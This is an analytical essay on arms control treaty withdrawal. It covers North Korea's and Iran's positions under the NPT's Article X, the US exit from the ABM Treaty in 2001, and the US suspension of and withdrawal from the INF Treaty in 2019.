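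Sources differ on North Korea's status under the treaty. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, writes that it withdrew illegally and without proper notice. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, other parties do not recognise the exit as legally valid. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes North Korea among the 191 parties but calls its withdrawal legally contested, while DW reports that governments generally treat it as having left. The parties have avoided settling the matter. In 2003, at their first meeting after North Korea announced its withdrawal, the chair kept the country's nameplate in his custody so that nobody would have to decide whether to display it.

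The treaty's parties have reasons to avoid deciding whether North Korea's exit was valid. If they accept it, they accept that a state can break the treaty, leave on a day's notice and owe nothing more under it. If they reject it, they must count a state that has carried out six nuclear tests as a non-nuclear party.

The IAEA referred North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action that spring, largely because China objected. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test of 9 October 2006. Resolution 1718, which it adopted unanimously five days later, banned the sale to North Korea of major weapons, luxury goods, and items useful for nuclear and missile programmes. It also froze the assets of people and organisations involved in those programmes.

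In Resolution 1718, the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and ordered it to meet the obligations of NPT parties. This made the legal dispute less important, because the order bound North Korea whether or not the treaty still did. But the order came almost four years after the announcement, when North Korea already had a weapon to test, and North Korea has not complied.

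### Proposals to tighten Article X

North Korea's announcement led several governments to propose tougher consequences for leaving the treaty. The European Union, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, among others, submitted papers to NPT meetings between 2004 and 2010. Amending the treaty was impractical, because an amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and then binds only the states that ratify it. The governments mostly proposed that the parties agree on what the existing text already implied, and suggested measures that states could take outside the treaty.

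One proposal would make clear that a state remains liable for breaches it committed before it left the treaty. This largely restates the Vienna Convention's general rule that ending a treaty does not erase the legal consequences of what happened under it. The proposal's practical value would be to stop a violator from arguing that leaving ended its liability, though someone would still have to enforce that liability.

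Other governments wanted a departing state to return the nuclear equipment and material it had acquired as a party, or at least to keep them under permanent inspection. Suppliers can require this in their export contracts without amending the treaty. A state that leaves to build a bomb is unlikely to return its reactors, but the contract would make keeping them unlawful and give the supplier a legal claim. Such a contract would have made little difference at Yongbyon, where North Korea had built its main plutonium-producing reactor itself.

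Several papers also called for the Security Council and the treaty's parties to meet automatically whenever a state gave notice of withdrawal. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, went further and wanted the Council to adopt a general resolution in advance, keeping any state the IAEA had found in breach under inspection even if it withdrew. Permanent members might agree to such a rule more easily before they knew which of their friends it would affect, but the Council has not adopted one.

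The Council took up milder versions of these ideas in Resolution 1887, which it passed unanimously in September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the events the departing state described, but did not commit itself to any penalty. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it left. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to the return of nuclear material and equipment, and urged them to require continued inspection if a buyer ended its agreement with the IAEA, but it made neither condition mandatory.

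The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, opposed the tighter readings of Article X, and Iran and Egypt were among the most vocal critics. They argued that withdrawal is a sovereign right, and that adding conditions by interpretation would amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure. They also objected to a larger role for the Security Council, whose permanent members are the states that promised to disarm and, in the view of many non-nuclear parties, have not done so. Besides the possibility of leaving, a non-nuclear state has few other ways to put pressure on them.

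The first objection is strong against any rule that would bar a state from leaving or require the Security Council's consent, but weaker against the three main proposals. A state that remains liable for its earlier breaches, or has agreed to return a reactor, can still leave. The complaint about the Council is harder to answer, because even if the Council had to meet automatically, any of its five permanent members could still protect an ally with its veto.

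The United Nations listed measures to address withdrawal among the expected subjects of the 2026 Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, so it adopted nothing on withdrawal. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to one paragraph, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, and Iran would not accept it.

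By then the president of the conference had also removed the paragraph on North Korea from the draft, apparently because Russia objected. South Korea's delegate regretted that the document could not convey "even a simple message" about its neighbour, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031. The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document, but *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) argues that a treaty also draws its strength from political authority, which repeated failures erode. If Elbahtimy is right, leaving will damage a state's reputation less than it once did.

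### Iran stays in and keeps inspectors out

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board declared it in breach of its obligations, mainly for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. According to The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, the bombing badly damaged or destroyed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, and the IAEA cannot establish where much of it is.

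In July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending inspectors' access until the security of Iran's nuclear facilities was guaranteed. UN sanctions on Iran returned that September. Iran later allowed some visits to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones.

The NPT contains no suspension clause, and Iran denies that it has suspended the treaty. In November 2026 its foreign ministry said that its commitments remained in place and that only its cooperation with the IAEA was restricted (Outlook India, *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*). Iran's ambassador to the agency has said that the strikes make safe access to the damaged facilities materially impossible. That could explain a delay in entering a collapsed building, but not Iran's failure to report on its nuclear material, which requires no inspector on the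 site. In June 2026 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for refusing to report.

Israel and the United States began a second bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. A month later Malek Shariati, a member of Iran's parliament, introduced a bill to withdraw from the NPT, repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal and support new agreements on peaceful technology with partner countries. Iranian media said that parliament would treat the bill with "triple urgency". But parliament had not met in person since the bombing began, and the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, would also have had to review the bill, as Flatoff notes. While its lawmakers discussed leaving the treaty, Iran submitted five working papers to the NPT Review Conference.

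On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The last such referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against and, in a joint statement with Iran, said the decision had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore concluded that the Council was unlikely to act.

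Threats to leave the treaty multiplied that autumn. On 19 September, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided anything but might reconsider its membership if American and Israeli actions continued, according to Sputnik's *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit* (2026). The next day, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board. By October, one member of parliament counted ten such bills. On 31 October, Rezaei said it was unclear whether Iran would remain in the treaty after another war. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, answered the next day that Iran was a member and upheld its commitments, according to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation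 treaty* (2026).

Iran's parliament can make an exit lawful under Iranian law but cannot order one by itself. The supreme leader has the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The same article reports that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints him, had called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said parliament would urgently pass an exit law once the leadership had decided, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman said the leadership had not decided, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

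At the start of December 2026 Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not given notice of withdrawal, but it was adding conditions for inspections. The head of its atomic energy organisation said the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial in The Jewish Press.

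### The grounds Iran could give

If Iran did give notice, it could cite stronger grounds than North Korea had. Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, and the United States, one of the treaty's depositaries, have bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international inspection. The NPT does not forbid attacks on nuclear sites, so Iran could not easily call the bombing a material breach. But a party would understandably regard such an attack as an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject matter.

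Some Iranian politicians want to leave for other reasons. Ebrahim Rezaei, a member of the parliamentary committee, called withdrawal the "best response" to increased American economic pressure, which is much less related to the subject matter of the NPT. Other Iranians want nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A withdrawal notice that cited only the bombing could therefore be a pretext.

According to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Ιράν* (2026), the committee's spokesman asked in November whether the NPT is meant for peacetime or for wartime, when the United States is attacking nuclear facilities. Unlike the interwar naval treaties and the landmine ban, the NPT has no special rule for a party at war, so Iran could give notice during a bombing campaign and leave the treaty three months later.

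TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities* reports that another lawmaker, Abolfazl Zohrevand, said the strikes had already pushed Iran out of the treaty, so it did not need to announce anything. This has no basis in Article X, which lets a party leave only by giving notice. It would also let Iran avoid stating its reasons and waiting out the notice period.

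### Whether the threat is worth more than the exit

Several analysts think Iran gains more by threatening to leave than it would by leaving. Rahman Ghahremanpour, who works in Tehran, told DW that the threats are mainly meant to win concessions from Washington and European governments. Shahin Modarres, a researcher at LUISS University in Rome, argued that membership combined with limited inspections keeps others uncertain about Iran's capabilities and intentions. The current dispute is about compliance, but withdrawing would openly declare Iran's intent.

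The second argument is more convincing. By leaving the treaty, Iran would free itself from inspections it is already refusing, but lose some of the support it still has. Russia helps run the Bushehr plant, and such cooperation would be harder to justify if Iran were outside the treaty. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. In September, Russia and China defended Iran by calling its dispute with the IAEA a technical matter, which would be difficult to maintain if Iran had announced that it was leaving.

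There is less evidence that threatening to withdraw wins concessions. North Korea's threat did in 1993, but North Korea had given formal notice and its withdrawal was a day from taking effect. Iran has never given notice, and each time it repeats the threat without doing so, the threat becomes easier to ignore. Since June 2025, while Iranian politicians have talked of leaving, UN sanctions have returned, Israel and the United States have bombed Iran a second time, and the IAEA has referred it to the Security Council. The threat may have made some governments more cautious in private, but it did not prevent any of these things.

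### The notice period as a military danger

Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, thinks the main risk of leaving is how other countries would interpret it. He told DW that they would almost certainly take a withdrawal notice as a sign that Iran meant to develop nuclear weapons or keep the option open, which could raise the risk of further military action. Israel and the United States would then have three months to decide whether to attack before the withdrawal took effect.

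Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, makes a similar argument in an article summarised in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. He warns that leaving the treaty and deciding to build a weapon could make Iran more vulnerable to attack before it had a credible deterrent. That risk depends largely on Iran's breakout time, the time a state needs after it stops complying to gain the capability the treaty was meant to prevent. With working centrifuges, Iran might enrich its 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade in weeks. But the strikes wrecked its known enrichment plants, and turning the uranium into a usable weapon would take longer. If the whole process took more than three months, Iran's notice of withdrawal would expire before it had a deterrent.

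Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice without waiting for a withdrawal notice. Treaty membership did not protect Iran, so the extra danger of leaving may be smaller than Bayat and Mousavian suppose. A notice would still give the attackers a date to act by and a public justification, and governments that condemned the earlier strikes might be slower to condemn the next. Nobody attacked North Korea after it announced its withdrawal in 2003, but its experience is little guide to Iran's case because it had left the other parties only a day's warning and its artillery could reach Seoul.

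Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, another member of the parliamentary committee, has warned that withdrawal would suggest Iran was moving towards a bomb and allow other countries to act against it. He has also said that if Iran does change its nuclear policy, it should build the bomb first and withdraw afterwards, Outlook India reports. Iran would then avoid spending the dangerous three-month notice period without a bomb, but it would have to break the treaty in secret while still a party. The notice period is meant to give other states time to respond to a withdrawal, and the more a government fears their response, the more reason it has to do the forbidden work before giving notice.

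## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: the United States leaves in 2001

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. The treaty's exit clause was almost identical to the one North Korea would invoke thirteen months later. Unlike North Korea, the United States gave the full notice the clause required. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the American right to leave.

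### What the treaty limited

An anti-ballistic missile system tracks incoming missiles with radar and destroys them with interceptors. If one country builds such a system, its adversary has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). Strategists also worried that a well-defended country might strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few fired in return. If both sides remained exposed to retaliation, neither had much reason to attack.

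The treaty banned any defence covering a country's whole territory. Each party could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each, according to the Department of State (1972). The parties reduced this to one site each in 1974. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States deactivated its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976. Neither party could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

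The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a party's territory and face outwards. A large radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, but a state that already had them could add interceptors fairly quickly. The rule on location therefore lengthened the time a party would need to build a nationwide defence if it broke out of the treaty.

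Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but included the usual supreme-interests clause. A departing party had to give six months' notice, twice as long as under the NPT, and state the extraordinary events it believed had jeopardized its supreme interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) notes that treaties often allow withdrawal on notice, but few outside modern arms control attach such a condition.

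### A ground for leaving, named in 1972

The United States accepted limits on defences expecting that limits on offensive missiles would follow. The Interim Agreement, which the two governments signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, capped only the number of missile launchers, and only for five years. On 9 May 1972, before the signing, the head of the American delegation formally stated that if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive missiles within five years, American supreme interests "could be jeopardized", and that this would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty.

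The United States did not need the Soviet Union to accept this statement and gained no new legal right by making it, because Article XV already left the decision to the departing party. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty knowing that a failure in the offensive talks might end it, so it could hardly claim to be surprised if the United States later left on that ground. The statement also relied on a broad reading of the clause, since negotiators often fail to reach agreement and it is hard to call such a failure an extraordinary event.

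The two governments did not reach the wider agreement within five years. They signed one, SALT II, in June 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty anyway. It had just closed its own site and had no new defence ready to build, so leaving would mainly have freed the Soviet Union to expand the system around Moscow.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, its position broke the treaty. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But the radar closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars and was badly placed for watching satellites.

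The Reagan administration judged the radar a violation. It could have withdrawn under Article XV or treated the radar as a material breach, but it stayed in the treaty. It raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's body for compliance questions, and told the Soviet government that it would not conclude a new treaty on offensive arms until the violation was corrected. In August 1988 it warned that it might declare a material breach. By objecting repeatedly, it also kept its right to rely on the breach later.

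The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in 1987 and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. The demolition took until the early 1990s.

American patience was only one reason the Soviet Union gave up the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and might have given it up anyway. The Reagan administration was also not fully committed to the treaty. It was planning defences in space under its Strategic Defense Initiative and had adopted a disputed reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test them. Still, if the United States had left in 1984, the Soviet Union could lawfully have finished the radar and built others. The United States could also wait safely, because one unfinished radar without interceptors around it posed no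 immediate danger.

### The notice of December 2001

By 2001 the main pressure on the treaty came from American plans to defend the country against small numbers of missiles. The National Missile Defense Act, which SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* dates to 22 July 1999, made it national policy to deploy such a defence as soon as the technology allowed. George W. Bush campaigned for missile defence in 2000, and once he was president his officials told Russia that the treaty had to change or end.

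They considered more than one legal way to leave the treaty. According to the American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, indicated that the United States might use Article XV if Russia did not agree to changes within months, instead of relying on the general rule about a fundamental change of circumstances. Article XV was easier to use because the general rule sets much narrower conditions. Article XV only required the United States to decide that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, state why and wait six months.

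Some American conservatives thought the United States did not have to give notice. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong* argued that the treaty had ended automatically when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, because no successor state could carry out everything the Soviet Union had promised. The Bush administration gave formal notice anyway, which avoided a dispute about whether the treaty still existed. The American ambassador delivered the notice to the Russian government early on 13 December, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus received theirs a few hours later. All three had signed memoranda in 1997 tying them to the treaty's terms, according to Kellerhals, a writer for the US government's Washington File.

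The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the short diplomatic note in full. In it, the United States cited Article XV and noted that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It gave as its grounds that several states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy missile defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. The United States did not name any of these states or groups, or accuse Russia of any violation.

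Bush (2001) gave much the same reason in public in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. He said the treaty hindered the government's ability to develop protection against attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", and mentioned the attacks of 11 September.

### Whether the grounds fitted Article XV

The United States clearly followed the withdrawal procedure, and there is a good case that it met the clause's other requirements too. The spread of missiles was closely related to the subject of the treaty. In August 1998 North Korea had fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan, and Iran had tested a medium-range missile the month before. The 1972 bargain was based on the belief that the Soviet Union would not attack if it expected retaliation. An American government could honestly doubt that every new missile power would be deterred in the same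 way, and the treaty prevented it from building a national defence against even a handful of missiles. Article XV also left the decision to the departing party. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged on the day of the notice that the treaty allowed a party to leave in exceptional circumstances, although he thought this decision was a mistake.

Critics could reply that the notice described a trend rather than an event. States had been acquiring missiles gradually for almost thirty years, and the United States did not identify any event that had made this an emergency. The legal scholar Christol (2002), in *The 1972 ABM Treaty*, read the notice as relying on a fundamental change in circumstances. That describes the reasoning well, but the United States formally invoked only Article XV, which requires extraordinary events.

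The clause also requires that a party's supreme interests already be in jeopardy, but much of the danger described in the note lay in the future. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017. The test supported the American worry about where North Korea's programme was heading, but it came more than fifteen years after the note.

The note also stated that it had "recently been demonstrated" that some hostile groups were prepared to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States. The attackers of 11 September had used airliners, which no missile defence could have stopped. On the day the withdrawal took effect, Senator Jack Reed said that terrorists were more likely to use planes or ships than long-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. The attacks made leaving the treaty easier to defend in public, but the administration had been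 preparing to leave before they happened.

Reed also said that the technologies that would have broken the treaty were "mere concepts" and years away. This argument is less persuasive, because the treaty restricted development and testing as well as deployment. A government that wanted to test interceptors on ships had to leave the treaty before they were ready. The Congressional Research Service listed the limits on testing, and on giving other weapons a role against long-range missiles, among the most serious constraints on the administration's plans.

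On balance, the United States acted within its rights but stretched the meaning of "extraordinary events" considerably. Its stated reason for leaving was probably genuine, since it said it wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited and then built them. The reason could be true even though it also suited some officials who disliked arms control treaties in general.

A clause like those in the interwar naval treaties might have given the United States an option between staying in the ABM Treaty and leaving it. If the treaty had let both parties build a few more interceptors for each new missile power, the United States could have responded to North Korea while the ban on larger defences remained in force. The Clinton administration had proposed an amendment to permit a limited national defence, but Russia had refused it. By 2001 a few more interceptors might no longer have satisfied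 the United States, which wanted to test defences at sea and in the air as well as on land.

### What followed and what the withdrawal caused

The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Within days the United States began work on interceptor silos in Alaska, and it installed the first interceptors there in 2004. The treaty had forbidden a national defence of this kind, so the United States could not build the new system until the treaty ended.

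On 14 June Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which the two countries had signed in 1993 to cut each side's long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and to ban land-based missiles with several warheads each. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) quotes the ratification bill that the Russian parliament adopted in April 2000, which listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave START II. The United States had also named its ground for withdrawal in advance, in 1972, but Russia tied its ground to a specific act that anyone could recognise.

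Russia did not need START II's exit clause, because the treaty had never entered into force. Russia's ratification depended on the United States ratifying several 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty, and the United States had not ratified them. Russia therefore renounced only its duty as a signatory not to defeat START II's purpose before it took effect. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) links Russia's decision to tension over NATO's expansion as well as to the American withdrawal. The withdrawal ended any remaining chance for START II, but the treaty had been stalled for years and might never have taken effect.

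On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The withdrawal did not prevent this agreement. It also did not produce the reductions, since Bush had announced the same range in November 2001, a month before he gave notice, and later told the Senate that he would have made the cuts without Russia. The new treaty lacked START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads and had no inspection system of its own.

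The exit clause of the 2002 Moscow Treaty was looser than Article XV of the ABM Treaty. Either party could leave on three months' notice without claiming an extraordinary event, so the earlier argument over whether the spread of missiles counted as one could not recur. The American government told the Senate that the looser clause gave each side more flexibility to respond to unforeseen circumstances.

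The claim that the withdrawal started a new arms race is harder to assess. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at very high speed. He said Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed. Good Authority describes Avangard as designed specifically to get past Western missile defences, which fits his account.

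But in December 2001 Putin had said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia, because it had long had an effective way to overcome missile defences. Soviet engineers had worked on gliding warheads in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force and the Reagan administration was planning defences in space. Russia would have had to replace its ageing Soviet missiles anyway. The few dozen American interceptors in Alaska and California could not stop an attack by an arsenal of Russia's size, although Russian planners had to consider what the United States might build later. The end of the treaty probably gave these projects more money and urgency, and it certainly gave Putin a public justification for them, but Russia might well have built some of them even if the treaty had survived.

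### Who may decide to leave under American law

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who may end one. Presidents have usually taken the initiative, although Congress has sometimes done so or has approved a president's decision afterwards. Bush did not ask either chamber for consent in 2001.

A similar dispute had reached the Supreme Court in 1979, after President Jimmy Carter gave notice ending a defence treaty with Taiwan and Senator Barry Goldwater and other legislators sued. The trial court held that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or of Congress. The appeals court held that he did not, partly because the treaty's termination clause gave them no role. The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision and ordered the case dismissed, but the justices did not agree on why. Four thought the question was a political one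 for the president and Congress to settle, and a fifth thought the courts should wait until Congress had confronted the president. Only one justice addressed whether Carter could end the treaty alone, and he sided with Carter on the narrow ground that a president decides which foreign governments to recognise.

On 11 June 2002, two days before the ABM withdrawal took effect, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House sued Bush. They argued that a treaty is part of the supreme law of the land, so the president could not end one alone, just as he could not repeal a statute alone. Five days earlier, Kucinich had offered a resolution calling on Bush to seek Congress's approval, but the House voted 254 to 169 to set aside his appeal to have it considered.

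Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, that December without deciding whether Bush had acted constitutionally. He held that the members could not sue, because any injury was to Congress as an institution and not to them personally. He also held that ending a treaty was a political question, at least where Congress itself had not claimed a right to take part. He added that Russia might already have acted on the notice, and that foreign governments must be able to rely on what the United States tells them about its treaties. The members decided in January 2003 not to appeal, according to the Arms Control Association.

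No court has settled who may end a treaty for the United States. In practice, a president who uses a treaty's exit clause can expect to succeed unless Congress as a whole resists. In 1963 Harriman told Gromyko that the Senate would insist on a withdrawal clause in the test ban treaty. When Bush used such a clause in 2001, the Senate did not vote on whether the country's supreme interests were in jeopardy.

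## The INF Treaty: suspension and withdrawal in 2019

On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, whereas it had left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of any violation. Russia denied the INF charge, accused the United States of several violations and suspended the treaty too.

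### What the treaty banned

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could hit most of Western Europe from Soviet territory. The United States responded in 1983 by stationing its own intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe. In December 1987 the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and required both sides to destroy the ones they had. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

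Missiles of the same range remained legal on ships and aircraft. A party could test those missiles on land if it fired them from a fixed launcher that it used only for tests. After inspections ended in 2001, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check on the other.

The treaty had unlimited duration and the usual supreme-interests clause, which required six months' notice of withdrawal. It had no provision for suspension. If either party suspected a violation, it could call a meeting of a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, and the other party had to attend.

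### The 9M729 missile

Russia began testing a new cruise missile at its Kapustin Yar range in 2008. Because of the way Russia tested it, American intelligence agencies took several years to conclude that the missile violated the treaty. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, later said that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant to be launched from sea or air. Russia had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked illegal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range. Coats said the tests appeared designed to disguise the violation.

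The Obama administration began mentioning its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011 and first raised them with Russia in May 2013. Russia replied that it had investigated the matter and considered it closed. The administration briefed its NATO allies in January 2014, and in July the State Department publicly found Russia in violation, but did not identify the missile or publish its evidence. Russia denied the charge and complained that the United States had given no details to support it. The United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission in November 2016, which apparently settled nothing, and Russia began deploying the missile the next month.

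In late 2017 the Trump administration disclosed the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted that its range was legal. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. This was a weak answer because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, which one short flight could not establish. Coats also said that Russia had finished its test programme by 2015, two years before the flight Ryabkov described.

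In December 2017 the Trump administration adopted a plan to keep negotiating, impose economic penalties and begin research on an American missile. The treaty permitted the research as long as nobody built or flew the missile. But on 20 October 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The change surprised many observers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, and dismayed European governments.

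On 4 December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the treaty and said that the United States would suspend its own obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance. He said that the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile during those 60 days.

The allies moved closer to the American position. In October NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had said only that the most plausible assessment was that Russia was violating the treaty. On the day of Pompeo's ultimatum, NATO's foreign ministers concluded that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated it. Germany still wanted to save the treaty, but its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said in January that Russia should verifiably destroy the missile.

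When American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. On 23 January Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. It said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older model only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, calling the event a publicity exercise. They had a good technical reason, since nobody can tell how far a missile can fly by looking at its canister. But by refusing the exchange, the United States also passed up a chance to answer Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania.

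### Russia's counter-charges

That complaint was the most serious of three that Russia had been making for years. The American Aegis Ashore site in Romania fires defensive interceptors from the Mk-41, a launcher that the US Navy also uses to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Tomahawks have a range well over 500 kilometres, so Russia argued that the United States had put a banned launcher on land.

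The United States replied that the treaty covered only launchers of ground-launched missiles, and that nobody had fired such a missile from an Mk-41. It also said that the Romanian version shared only some parts with the naval one and lacked the software and fire-control equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. The United States was probably right about the treaty's wording. But Russia could not check the software from outside, and the treaty did not require the two versions to look different.

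Russia also objected to the target missiles the United States fires to test its defences, some of which use engines from old long-range missiles and fly about 1,000 kilometres. The United States answered that the treaty explicitly allowed old booster stages for research, and that it had never tested or deployed the targets as weapons.

The third complaint was about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift, which describes an armed drone fairly well. The United States answered that a drone returns to base after releasing its weapons, so it is an aircraft that carries missiles rather than a missile itself. This reading is more sensible, though the text alone does not require it.

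These arguments would not have excused the 9M729 even if they had been correct. A state whose treaty partner commits a material breach may suspend the treaty openly, but it may not secretly build the banned weapon while claiming to comply.

### Two legal steps on one day

The United States suspended the treaty with immediate effect because of Russia's material breach, and gave notice of withdrawal under Article XV, the treaty's exit clause. The American Society of International Law's journal reprints both statements in *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). The State Department based the suspension on customary international law, since the United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention. In the notice of withdrawal, it cited Russia's continued noncompliance as the extraordinary event that had jeopardized the supreme interests of the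 United States.

The suspension immediately freed the United States to produce, test and deploy missiles of the banned ranges. If it had given only notice of withdrawal, it would have remained bound by the treaty until 2 August while Russia kept its missiles deployed.

If the United States had only suspended the treaty, its legal position would have depended on a breach that Russia denied and no court had examined. If Russia's denial had been true, the suspension would itself have broken the treaty. Withdrawal under Article XV required no proof of a breach, so the United States could lawfully leave in August whoever was right about the missile. The notice of withdrawal also set an end date for its duty, as a suspending state, not to obstruct the treaty's return to operation.

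Withdrawal also avoided the question of whether the treaty had two parties or several. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken on the treaty along with Russia when the Soviet Union dissolved. If that made it a treaty with several parties, the United States could suspend it alone over a breach, but would need the agreement of the others to end it for everyone on that ground.

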